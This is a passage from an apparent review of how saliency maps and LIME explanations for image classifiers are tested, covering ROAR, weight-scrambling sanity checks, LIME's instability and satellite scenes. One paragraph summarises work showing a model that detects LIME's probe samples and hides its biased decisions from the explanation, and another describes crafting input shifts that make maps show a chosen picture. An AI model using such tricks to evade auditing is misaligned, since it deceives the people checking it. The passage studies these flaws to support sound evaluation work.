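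Expert masks are the most common substitute. Using them assumes that the classifier relies on the object, but on real images it often relies on something else. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* cites earlier findings that classifiers failed to recognise a cow on a beach and labelled an empty green hillside "herd of sheep". A faithful map of the hillside would highlight grass and score zero against any mask of sheep. Good masks are also scarce. Innani and colleagues say that computational pathology has no shared dataset with reference explanations, and they call for one annotated by several pathologists, to record how much they disagree.

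Fresz and colleagues avoid drawing masks by building mosaics. They place four ImageNet photographs in a two-by-two grid, two from the class of interest and two from other classes, and measure how much of the positive attribution falls on the correct two. This assumes that evidence for a class lies mainly in the photographs of that class. The assumption is weaker for similar classes, such as the two breeds of mountain dog in one of their mosaics. The test also shows only whether the attribution falls on the right photographs, not where in them the evidence lies.

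Synthetic images give more control. CLEVR-XAI, the dataset that accompanies *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, contains 10,000 computer-drawn scenes, each with 3 to 10 coloured shapes placed at random on a plain grey surface. The network answers questions about the scenes, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The background carries no information and only one object is relevant, so the software that draws the scene can also produce the mask. The correct mask becomes ambiguous when the questions get harder. If the question is how many objects are to the left of the grey cube, the mask might contain only the cube, or also the objects to be counted. The CLEVR-XAI study provides three masks for each of its 100,000 complex questions.

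The remaining option is a task in which the researcher knows what signal separates the classes. One earlier dataset consists of drawings of flowers that differ in a known feature, such as the colour of the petals or the stem. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* uses electrical signals in which the position of each disturbance is known, although high scores are trivial when a disturbance lasts for nearly the whole recording. A known signal establishes where the useful information is, but a network may need only part of it, such as one edge of a petal. Relevance mass accuracy allows for this by measuring only how much of the attribution falls inside the mask, whereas intersection over union also gives a lower score when the map leaves part of the mask empty.

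## Photographs: the tests that first cast doubt on saliency maps

Researchers at first judged saliency maps mostly by how they looked. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) traces a series of methods up to 2017 whose inventors offered cleaner pictures as evidence of progress. In 2017 and 2018, researchers at Google Brain designed three tests of whether a clean picture had anything to do with the network. The tests used mainly photographs and small images of handwritten digits, and did not cover LIME.

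### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, started from a change that leaves every prediction alone. They trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 for the black background to 1 for the white strokes. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer to compensate. If the shift is $m$ and a first-layer neuron has weights $w$ and constant term $b$, the new constant term is $b - w^\top m$, and the neuron's total input stays the same:

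$$w^\top (x+m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b$$

The two networks therefore give identical scores for the same digit, and Kindermans and colleagues argued that their maps should be identical too.

Plain gradients passed the test, as did guided backpropagation, a variant that sets negative values to zero at each rectifier on the way back to the pixels. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values failed. For example, with a weight of 2, a stroke pixel in the original images has the value 1 and gets a credit of 2, while a background pixel has the value 0 and gets 0. After the shift, the stroke pixel has the value 0 and gets 0, while the background pixel has the value −1 and gets −2, so the credit has moved from the digit to the background.

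LRP failed for the same reason, since it implicitly uses zero as its reference point. Integrated Gradients passed when the baseline was the darkest value in the dataset and failed when it was zero, which is the value of the white strokes in the shifted images. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method whose maps it averaged.

Kindermans and colleagues also showed how someone could exploit this. They calculated a shift that would make the gradient times input map look like a picture they had chosen, a hand-drawn cat, and limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed readable. The maps from gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients then showed the cat as the explanation for a digit.

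Integrated Gradients fails here only because the test shifts the image but not the baseline. Its formula uses the difference between the two and the gradients on the path between them, so adding the same shift to both leaves the map unchanged, even if the shift is a picture of a cat. The test is therefore better read as a warning about baseline values than as a refutation of the method. The warning matters most when preprocessing makes it unclear what a pixel value of zero represents. For instance, many image pipelines first subtract the average colour, so zero represents that average rather than black.

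### Deleting pixels and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) addressed the problem that deletion scores rely on blanked-out photographs, which are unfamiliar to the network. When a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs were blanked, the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.7 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on photographs blanked in the same way reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the information was still there, so the first network's accuracy fell largely because the images were unfamiliar.

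Their test, ROAR (short for RemOve And Retrain), has three steps:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the damaged images, and measure their accuracy on the damaged test images.

A good map should find the pixels that matter, so lower accuracy after removing them is better. Hooker and colleagues scored 18 variants of the methods on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes), training five networks for each setting. As controls, they added a random ranking of pixels and a Sobel filter (a simple edge detector), neither of which uses the network. The table gives the percentage accuracy after removing 90 per cent of the pixels.

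| Ranking used to remove pixels | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| None (whole images) | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Sobel edge filter | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Plain gradient | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.8 | 75.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0 | 83.1 |
| SmoothGrad, squared before averaging | 12.4 | 8.3 |

After the nine tenths of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest were deleted, a new network still recognised dishes almost as well as on whole photographs. Hooker and colleagues concluded that the basic methods were no better than random guessing and that only the squared version of SmoothGrad and the similar VarGrad clearly beat it.

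Part of that result comes from ranking pixels by signed values, which counted a pixel with a strongly negative slope as one of the least important. Simonyan and colleagues had ignored the sign in their original gradient maps. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values, so that only their size affected the ranking, all three basic methods did slightly better than random.

The shape of the deleted area matters more. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two ways of deleting pixels at random from another set of bird photographs. With half the image deleted, accuracy was 71 per cent if the missing pixels were scattered and 28 per cent if they formed one rectangle. A network can fill in scattered gaps from the neighbouring pixels, but not a large hole. Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from a range of methods. Blurring cannot add information about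 the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

This casts doubt on the high scores as well as the low ones. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread over the image. Some of the large lead that squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad had may therefore come from the shape of the area they removed.

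The same problem affects Grad-CAM, which Hooker and colleagues left out. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tentatively attributes Grad-CAM's good ROAR score on small photographs to the smoothness of its maps. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method raised their score to about the same level. Random controls have since become common, including on satellite scenes, but a fair control for ROAR would be a random map as smooth as the map under test.

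### Scrambling the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the best-known of the three tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They reasoned that if a map explains what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map.

In the weight test, they replaced the learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down towards the pixels, and recomputed the map at each stage. They also scrambled single layers, leaving the rest intact. They scrambled the main network, Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, in 17 stages. They repeated the test on two smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, using MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes.

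The label test used the two smaller datasets. For each, it compared the maps of a network trained on the true labels with those of a network trained on shuffled training labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. The second network can only guess on new images.

They measured the similarity of two maps with Spearman rank correlation, which shows whether the maps put the pixels in the same order of importance. They calculated it both with and without the signs of the maps' values. For ImageNet they also used SSIM and HOG, which compares the directions of local edges in the two maps.

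| Method | Weights scrambled | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Outline stays visible, signs change | Outline stays visible, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation, alone or multiplied by Grad-CAM | Almost no change | Digit still highlighted |

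The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, while guided backpropagation and its product with Grad-CAM failed. For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on the measure. After several stages of scrambling the network's weights, a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the map, and the map's rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the signs of the values were ignored. When the signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost at once.

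Grad-CAM also passed less clearly than the summary suggests. On ImageNet, its SSIM scores were among the highest, close to those of the two methods that failed.

In one example, Adebayo and colleagues compared two guided backpropagation maps, one from a network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray and one from the same network with random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable. Other researchers later ran this random-weight test on chest X-rays.

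### Why the maps resemble an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an ordinary edge detector, which uses no training data and no network. The output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. It also highlighted features that seemed relevant to the class, because people expect an explanation of "bird" to show the outline of a bird.

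They traced the resemblance to convolution itself, using a network with one 3 by 3 filter $w$, a rectifier and a final sum. Let $a$ be 1 wherever the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. The slope of the score $S$ for pixel $p$ is then

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{d} w_d\, a_{p+d}$$

where $d$ runs over the nine steps from the pixel to itself and its eight neighbours. In a uniform patch of sky, $a$ is the same at all nine positions, so every pixel gets the same slope. At an edge, the pattern of ones and zeros changes and so does the slope. Outlines can therefore appear in the map whatever the weights are.

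Methods that multiply by the pixel values also get outlines from the image itself. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that, given an image of the digit 0, these methods tend to produce a 0 even for a network trained on random labels. The effect is strongest on digit images like this one, where the background pixels are exactly zero.

### A different task reverses the result

An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a saliency map of a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map of an untrained network may well highlight it too. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the two maps can therefore match even if the method has no fault. ImageNet photographs, which often have one centred object, could produce the same effect.

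They built tasks in which the correct map would differ from an untrained network's map. In one, they paired small ImageNet photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted both pictures for a network with random weights, but only the espresso for the trained one. Guided backpropagation also passed a test on digits with an added shape, where one network had to name the digit and another the shape.

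Yona and Greenfeld compared these maps by eye, the practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. Their examples still refute the broad claim in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some popular methods are independent of the model. Guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, although on ordinary photographs the effect may be too small to see. Yona and Greenfeld also concluded that if both plain gradients and guided backpropagation can pass, the test may be too weak to help anyone choose between them.

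### Noise scores well, and scrambling leaves structure behind

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) begin by pointing out that although guided backpropagation does badly on the weight test, it clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on 1,000 ImageNet photographs at finding the patches that lowered the class probability when blurred. Several versions of LRP, a method that Binder and four of his co-authors had helped to invent, also clearly beat both.

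They gave two explanations. The first concerns SSIM, which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ measures how far maps $A$ and $B$ vary together, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each varies, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated random numbers have a $\sigma_{AB}$ of about zero, so their similarity is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Adebayo and colleagues had in fact compared their maps with random ones and found similarities near zero, but they used this only to check the scale. A method that returned fresh noise each time would pass with top marks, and noisy gradient maps get some of the same benefit.

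The second explanation is that the test scrambles the network from the top down, so the lower layers stay intact until late in the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake cannot influence the output, however the upper layers are scrambled, and a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after. Strong signals also tend to survive scrambling. Binder and colleagues proved that if one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3 per cent chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one after random reweighting.

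Scrambling one layer hardly changes the output of some networks. ResNets, for example, have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unaltered. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one late layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores stayed closely correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should then change little too, so a method could score better on a test that rewards change only by being less faithful.

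Binder and colleagues would keep the test as a yes-or-no check of whether scrambling has any effect, but stop using it to rank the methods that pass. The mathematics supports this. Their blurring experiment is weaker evidence because, as they acknowledge, it also feeds the network unnatural images.

### The repaired tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed two repairs to the test in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023) and reported the full experiments in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). The Smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before the comparison, and scrambles the network's layers from the bottom up. Gradient methods did noticeably worse on it, as Binder and colleagues' argument predicts. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise seems to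 explain only a small part of the differences.

The Efficient version avoids similarity measures by testing whether a map's entropy rises when the network is scrambled. Klotz and colleagues use this test on satellite scenes. Hedström and colleagues tried it on ten methods, with ImageNet, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. No method was best throughout, and even with the whole network scrambled, none produced maps as disordered as random numbers. They concluded that all ten fall short, which assumes that a scrambled network should produce a random-looking map. The one-filter calculation gives a reason to doubt this assumption, because a network with random weights still responds to edges and a faithful map would show them.

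The repaired tests have not settled whether Grad-CAM passes. In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) applied the original test and both repaired versions to 90 networks trained on parts of ImageNet. Grad-CAM scored zero or close to it on all three, however accurate the network was. They treated low scores as good on every test and concluded that these metrics do not suit Grad-CAM. By Hedström and colleagues' definitions, however, the scores conflict. A similarity near zero clearly passes the original test, but a near-zero rise in entropy on the Efficient version means that scrambling left the map about as disordered as before.

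### What a pass or a fail shows

Researchers still use the weight test, and its outcome can still depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), two measures disagreed about the maps built into a new image classifier. Maps from before and after scrambling had a cosine similarity of 0.96, which looks like a failure, but their top tenth of pixels overlapped by only 0.11, about what chance would give. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings and uses rank correlation and HOG instead.

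A failure shows that, for the one task and network design tested, a method's maps are nearly the same for a trained network and a scrambled one. That is reason enough not to use the method to look for faults in that network, but, as Chaszczewicz notes, it does not show that the method ignores the weights in general. A failure is even weaker evidence if only the top of the network was scrambled. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one new method's maps kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 after the last three layers received random weights, but all the layers below were still intact.

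Passing a test can rule out one specific problem with a method. The maps in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) look like an edge detector's output, so the paper compared the maps for 100 ImageNet photographs before and after scrambling the whole network. The highlighted regions overlapped by just 0.04, which rules out a pure edge detector but does not show that the regions were the right ones. A program that used the network's weights only to seed a random number generator, then displayed the random numbers as a map, would pass both the weight test and the label test.

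## LIME: does the same image get the same explanation twice?

The three Google Brain tests did not include LIME. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM always return the same map for the same image and network, but LIME may not, because it chooses at random which superpixels to cover.

The result also depends on three settings: the segmentation, the baseline value and the bandwidth of the closeness weights. More samples reduce the variation that random sampling causes in the coefficients, but changing a setting can shift the values they vary around.

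### One classifier, several answers

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if either of two identical regions is present and 0 if neither is, much like the two-input network with the capped score. Covering one region at a time never changes the output, so each region gets an importance of 0. LIME fits a linear model to all four on/off combinations, and its answer depends on their weights:

| Regions visible | Output | Equal weights | Closeness weights |
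|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left only | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Right only | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Resulting coefficient of each region | | 0.5 | 0.2 |

With equal weights, a region's coefficient is the mean output when it is visible minus the mean output when it is covered, which is 1 − 0.5. For other weights, let $w$ be the weight of each sample with one region covered and $v$ the weight of the sample with both covered. Minimising the weighted squared error gives each region

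$$\beta = \frac{v(1+w)}{w + v(2+w)}$$

With $w = 0.5$ and $v = 0.1$, this is 0.15 / 0.75, or 0.2. As $v$ shrinks towards zero, so does the coefficient, and LIME's result approaches that of occlusion. The difference comes only from the settings, since the model is the same throughout.

The other two settings, the segmentation and the baseline value, also affect the coefficients. If the segmentation puts both regions in one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1. If the baseline value looks so much like the regions that the classifier still detects them, their coefficients are 0.

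Because sampling is random, a run may also miss some combinations. In ten draws, there is a 6 per cent chance ($0.75^{10}$) that both regions are never covered together. Every output is then 1, so both coefficients are 0. With 100 draws, this almost never happens.

### What more samples can cure

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's coefficients settle on a limit as the number of samples grows. The limit depends on the model, the image and the three settings. For a model with outputs between 0 and 1 and an image with $d$ superpixels, the coefficients come within a distance $\epsilon$ of the limit, with probability at least $1-\eta$, once the number of samples reaches the order of

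$$n \gtrsim \epsilon^{-2}\, d^{7}\, e^{4/\nu^2} \log\frac{8d}{\eta}$$

At the default bandwidth of $\nu = 0.25$, the exponential factor alone is about $6 \times 10^{27}$. The bound gives a sufficient number of samples, and LIME may need fewer. In the paper's test with a simple shape detector and a handwritten digit, runs of 1,000 samples came close to the predicted limit. The bound still suggests that explanations become less stable with more superpixels or a narrower bandwidth.

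Under the same theory, the bandwidth does not affect the limiting coefficients if the model is linear. The two-region classifier's coefficients moved from 0.5 to 0.2 because the classifier is not linear.

### Repeated runs on photographs and scans

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) ran LIME with ten random seeds on each of 100 ImageNet photographs, keeping the superpixels fixed so that only the sampling varied. They compared the top 20 superpixels from each pair of runs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in either. At a bandwidth of 0.25, the index was only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, so two runs shared about 11 of their top 20. Two random lists of 20 would share about 7 if the photograph had 60 superpixels.

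That result probably overstates the problem for someone using LIME's defaults. Tan and colleagues measured closeness by Euclidean distance, whereas the default that Garreau and Mardaoui analysed is cosine distance. When half of an image's 20 superpixels are covered, Euclidean distance gives the sample a weight of about $10^{-70}$, compared with about 0.5 for cosine distance. With weights as tiny as the Euclidean ones, the penalty on large coefficients outweighs the data and pushes the coefficients towards zero.

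The widest bandwidth in the same study, 5, may be a better guide, because most samples keep a substantial weight there. At this bandwidth, a modified version of LIME is nearly equivalent to sampling by fair coin tosses with equal weights. It scored 0.66 with 1,024 samples, or about 16 shared superpixels out of 20. This is much better than 11 out of 20, but a user who looks only at the top few regions could still see different ones on the next run.

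*SAM* (2020), a study of how settings affect saliency maps, found that LIME maps often changed with the random seed. It also found that training classifiers to withstand small pixel changes did not consistently make the maps more stable. The likely reason is that LIME covers whole patches, which this training does not prepare a classifier for.

Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar (2025) found the same instability on medical scans. In *MindfulLIME*, they ran LIME ten times on each of 200 chest X-rays. With each of the three segmentation algorithms they used, raising the number of samples from 1,000 to 4,000 reduced the instability but did not remove it.

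Chowdhury and Dubey (2026) say in *MOXIE* that earlier work on Alzheimer's disease found substantial variation between repeated LIME runs on brain MRI, but they give no figure. The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* describes a network that predicted people's cognitive scores over five years. LIME highlighted the medial temporal lobe and other structures, in line with some earlier reports, but its attributions were often unstable across runs. A single map that matches expectations is therefore weak evidence, because the next run might not match them.

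### What more samples cannot cure

Segmentation can affect the explanation more than sampling does. With Garreau and Mardaoui's shape detector, LIME gives a neighbouring superpixel about half the credit even if it contains only a few pixels of the shape. A slight shift in a boundary could therefore push an important region out of the top five.

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect on scanned invoices, budgets and forms. It compares two standard superpixel algorithms, Quickshift (LIME's default) and SLIC, with segmentations suited to a page, such as boxes around blocks of text. The table shows five of the paper's nine segmentations. Agreement is the average rank correlation between repeated runs.

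| Segmentation | Agreement | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes, rest of the page as one region | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Plain grid of 4 by 4 cells | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

The plain grid ignores the text but gave the most consistent results, which suggests that much of the gain comes from having only 16 regions to estimate. When Telnoff and colleagues combined text boxes with ever finer grids, agreement fell from 0.88 to 0.62, as expected from the theory.

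Poorly chosen superpixels can also hide a fault in the classifier. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that are specific to their class, and earlier studies found that classifiers use them as a shortcut. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC, the code ranked in the top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. The SLIC superpixels merged the small code with the blank paper around it, so LIME cannot separate the two even with more samples.

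It is hard to say which segmentation is best for other images. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) compared four algorithms on biological images. Quickshift was the worst match for the regions a person had marked, and Compact-Watershed was the best. *AttributionLab* (2023) tests explanation methods in controlled settings. LIME passed the paper's faithfulness test with regions from a large segmentation model, but failed some versions of the test with regions from Quickshift or another standard algorithm.

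The baseline value also affects LIME's explanations, even with large samples. Tan and colleagues filled the covered superpixels with black, white, red, blue, yellow or the superpixel's own mean colour. The Jaccard index between the resulting explanations stayed below 0.7 with more than 2,000 samples. Some of that disagreement is probably sampling error, but some would remain however many samples LIME drew, because the explanation it converges to depends on the fill colour, even for a linear model.

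Within one image, the same fill can also affect a nearly uniform superpixel differently from a heavily textured one, as Laguna, Heidenreich and colleagues point out in their paper on *ExpLIMEable*, a tool for comparing LIME settings on MRI scans of brain tumours.

### Repairs that make the answer repeatable

The simplest fix is to average several runs. *NeuroNet19*, which presents a brain-tumour classifier, averages 20 LIME runs on one MRI image. This is roughly equivalent to a single run with 20 times as many samples, so it cuts the random error to about a fifth, but the explanation still depends on LIME's settings. Chowdhury et al. (2026), in *Enhancing Explainable AI for Medical Imaging*, also combined repeated runs to explain a network that predicts the stage of Alzheimer's disease. They report significantly better results than existing methods on two metrics, the Confidence Impact Ratio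 and the Decision Impact Ratio. The names suggest that these metrics measure how the highlighted regions affect the model rather than how well repeated runs agree.

Extra runs are slow because LIME spends most of its running time querying the classifier, as *BayLIME* (2020) notes. *S-LIME* (2021) uses a statistical test to decide how many samples a stable explanation needs, but according to Tan and colleagues, that stability requires much more computation.

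Choosing the samples better takes less computation. With 100 superpixels, fair coin tosses almost always leave between 35 and 65 of them visible, so LIME rarely tests images that are nearly complete. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) reports that random sampling sometimes produces coefficients so small and nearly uniform that they identify no region, and proposes stratified sampling instead.

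Tan and colleagues' fix draws samples close to the original photograph more often, then counts every sample equally instead of weighting it by closeness. With enough samples, it converges to the same explanation as LIME, and at a bandwidth of 0.25 it gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples. But by the paper's formula, the chance of covering any given superpixel at this bandwidth is about one in nine million. If the experiments followed that formula, nearly every sample was the untouched photograph, so the agreement between runs provides very little information about the regions.

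Another of their versions adds random noise to the image, so it needs no baseline value. It scored about 0.91 on the Jaccard index at 1,024 samples, whatever the bandwidth. Like SmoothGrad, it measures how the model responds to noise rather than to losing a region.

Deterministic variants of LIME remove the random sampling. Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar's MindfulLIME first covers each superpixel on its own, then covers combinations of neighbours, and keeps the samples on which the classifier is confident enough. They report 100 per cent stability, as expected of a procedure with no random step. They also report that the regions it highlights are closer to radiologists' markings than LIME's are.

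However, a fixed search can miss the same evidence every time. Suppose the two regions in the example lie far apart, like signs of disease in both lungs. A search that covers only small groups of neighbouring regions never covers both at once, so it gives each region 0 on every run. *OptiLIME* (2020) argues similarly that an earlier deterministic variant, which uses training examples instead of random samples, is stable but may approximate the model badly where training examples are scarce.

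### MOXIE: several explanations for one prediction

Chowdhury and Dubey question whether one explanation is enough. Their method, MOXIE, searches for sets of segments that keep the classifier's confidence close to its original value while showing as little of the image as possible. It starts with 50 random sets, then recombines and alters the better ones for 50 generations. It returns every set except those for which the search found another that was better on one goal and at least as good on the other. In the two-region example, either region alone preserves the output, so "left only" and "right only" are equally good answers, which a pair of coefficients cannot express.

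They tested MOXIE on 50 images of blood cells and 50 of skin lesions, using four segmentation methods and giving LIME the same 2,500 classifier queries. On the blood cells, showing the classifier only LIME's top five segments changed its confidence by more than 0.9 in 76 to 80 per cent of images. For one skin cancer, the confidence fell from 0.99 to almost zero. MOXIE's sets for the same image show how much more the classifier needed:

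| Share of segments shown | Classifier's confidence |
|---|---|
| 15% | 0.02 |
| 22% | 0.20 |
| 36% | 0.69 |

The larger sets add surrounding skin and parts of the image border, but leave out some segments that the smaller sets include. Chowdhury and Dubey conclude that the classifier is sensitive to regions outside the lesion. The black fill could also explain this, since a picture with less black looks more like the training images.

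MOXIE beat LIME on every image by the main metric, which combines confidence and compactness. The comparison favours MOXIE because it optimises both quantities and can be scored on many explanations per image, while LIME is scored on one. On the blood cells, MOXIE found an explanation that was at least as good on both goals, and better on one, for only 27 to 39 per cent of LIME's explanations. The skin images were also an easy test, because the classifier labelled 38 of the 50 as ordinary moles and stayed almost fully confident when given about 1 per cent of the image.

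MOXIE's search is random too. Chowdhury and Dubey ran it ten times per image and reported the average quality of the results, but not whether the runs found the same segments. Their results show that one prediction can have several explanations, but not whether a user who ran MOXIE twice would get the same set.

### Stable and still misleading

Explanations can be stable but not very faithful. In the document study, treating the page outside the text boxes as one region gave more consistent explanations than SLIC did, but worse insertion and deletion scores. The scores are not strictly comparable, because one step can cover most of a page with the first method but only a small patch with SLIC.

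Even without sampling error, LIME can give the same explanation for two different classifiers. When the fit uses all four combinations with equal weights, each region gets 0.5 whether the classifier needs only one region or both. With the closeness weights, each region gets 0.2 if either is enough and 0.8 if both are needed, so it makes sense to compute the coefficients at more than one bandwidth. For tissue slides, Innani and colleagues recommend checking repeated runs by rank correlation and testing fidelity separately with insertion or deletion curves.

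Someone can also build a model to deceive LIME. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), using tables of personal records rather than images. LIME's altered samples often look unlike real data, so a model can detect them and behave harmlessly on them while still making biased decisions on real cases. LIME's explanation then reflects the harmless behaviour, and may do so on every run.

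One defence is to make LIME's samples harder to tell from real data. Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar describe a method that uses a second neural network to generate realistic samples. On three datasets, this method made LIME better at exposing deceptive models. For medical images, *MedLIME* proposes generative masking as part of a wider redesign of LIME.

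## Satellite scenes: a test of both the methods and the metrics

Covering part of an image can produce a misleading explanation. When Klotz and colleagues put a black rectangle over part of an overhead image of farmland, the network's probability for "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99. The occlusion formula therefore gives the hidden field an importance of −0.09, as if it were evidence against farmland. With most of the pixels black, the probability was still 0.38.

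Klotz and colleagues test five explanation methods (Occlusion, LIME, Grad-CAM, LRP and DeepLIFT) on satellite and aerial scenes, along with ten of the metrics used to score such methods. Tests of this kind are rare in remote sensing, the study of the Earth from aircraft and satellites. *Opening the Black-Box* (Höhl, Obadic and colleagues, 2024) reviewed explainable AI in the field. According to Klotz and colleagues, only 16 of the roughly 200 publications in that review used metrics, and the vast majority judged the maps by eye.

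### How satellite scenes differ from photographs

Unlike most photographs, a land-cover scene isn't divided into a subject and a background, because every pixel belongs to some class, such as forest, water or farmland. One image often contains several classes, and the network has to predict all of them. A single class can also fill the frame with much the same texture, so almost any part of the image is enough to identify the class.

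Satellite sensors also differ from ordinary cameras. Höhl and colleagues note that one satellite image can cover thousands of square kilometres, and many sensors record wavelengths outside the visible range. Radar sends out its own signal, which produces shadows, geometric distortions and speckle that ordinary cameras don't.

Klotz and colleagues used three datasets, which differ in most of these respects:

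| Dataset | Area covered | Pixel size | Image width in pixels | Bands | Classes | Average classes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigEarthNet | Ten European countries | 10 m | 120 | 10 | 19 | 2.95 |
| DeepGlobe | Thailand, Indonesia, India | 0.5 m | 120 | 3 | 6 | 1.71 |
| Five Billion Pixels | China | 4 m | 256 | 4 | 24 | 2.61 |

They trained a ResNet-50 on BigEarthNet and a smaller ResNet-18 on each of the other two.

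### What this does to each method

The repeated texture makes occlusion less reliable. Klotz and colleagues moved a 50-pixel square across each image, which hides about 17 per cent of a BigEarthNet scene and 4 per cent of a Five Billion Pixels scene. If farmland fills the frame, plenty of it stays visible at every step, as in the two-region example. The fill is also a problem in multispectral images. A "black" square sets all ten bands to zero, but some radiation always reaches the near-infrared bands.

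LIME hides more of the image at a time, but often not enough. Klotz and colleagues divided each scene into 15 superpixels. If each superpixel has an even chance of being hidden, only about 2 per cent of the samples hide 12 or more. If the network recognises farmland in nearly all the other samples, the linear model has almost no variation to explain, so it gives every superpixel a similar, small coefficient.

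LRP has a different problem. It conserves relevance, meaning that the relevance of all pixels must add up to the class score, so a class that covers more ground gets less relevance per pixel. In one DeepGlobe scene, the network predicted farmland and urban land with about equal confidence, but the farmland covered a larger area. Relevance reached only 0.02 per pixel on the farmland map, compared with 0.18 on the urban map. A viewer comparing the maps on one colour scale might conclude that the network had barely detected the farmland.

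For Grad-CAM, the trouble comes from averaging the gradients. Klotz and colleagues cite an earlier study in which it highlighted only one of five airplanes in a scene. They consider two objects that each cover $N$ of the $Z$ cells in a feature map, with slopes $g_1$ and $g_2$ on those cells and zero elsewhere. The feature map's single weight is then

$$\alpha = \frac{N}{Z}(g_1 + g_2)$$

If the slopes are 0.8 and 0.2, both objects get the same weight, although the score is four times as sensitive to the first. If they are 0.8 and −0.8, the weight is zero and that feature map contributes nothing for either object.

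This calculation shows how Grad-CAM can give unequal objects equal credit. It does not fully explain the missing airplanes, since two airplanes that activate the same feature map equally strongly would both appear. Grad-CAM would highlight one more strongly if they activated different feature maps, or the same one to different degrees. Coarse resolution probably also contributes, because the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet reduces a 120-pixel image to a 4-by-4 grid, where neighbouring objects easily merge.

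### Testing the metrics first

To find out how much these problems matter, Klotz and colleagues needed metrics they could rely on. Without a ground truth, nobody can check whether a metric gives the right score, but it is possible to check whether it behaves consistently. They used MetaQuantus, a procedure for meta-evaluation that Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, developed on photographs and handwritten digits. It works as follows:

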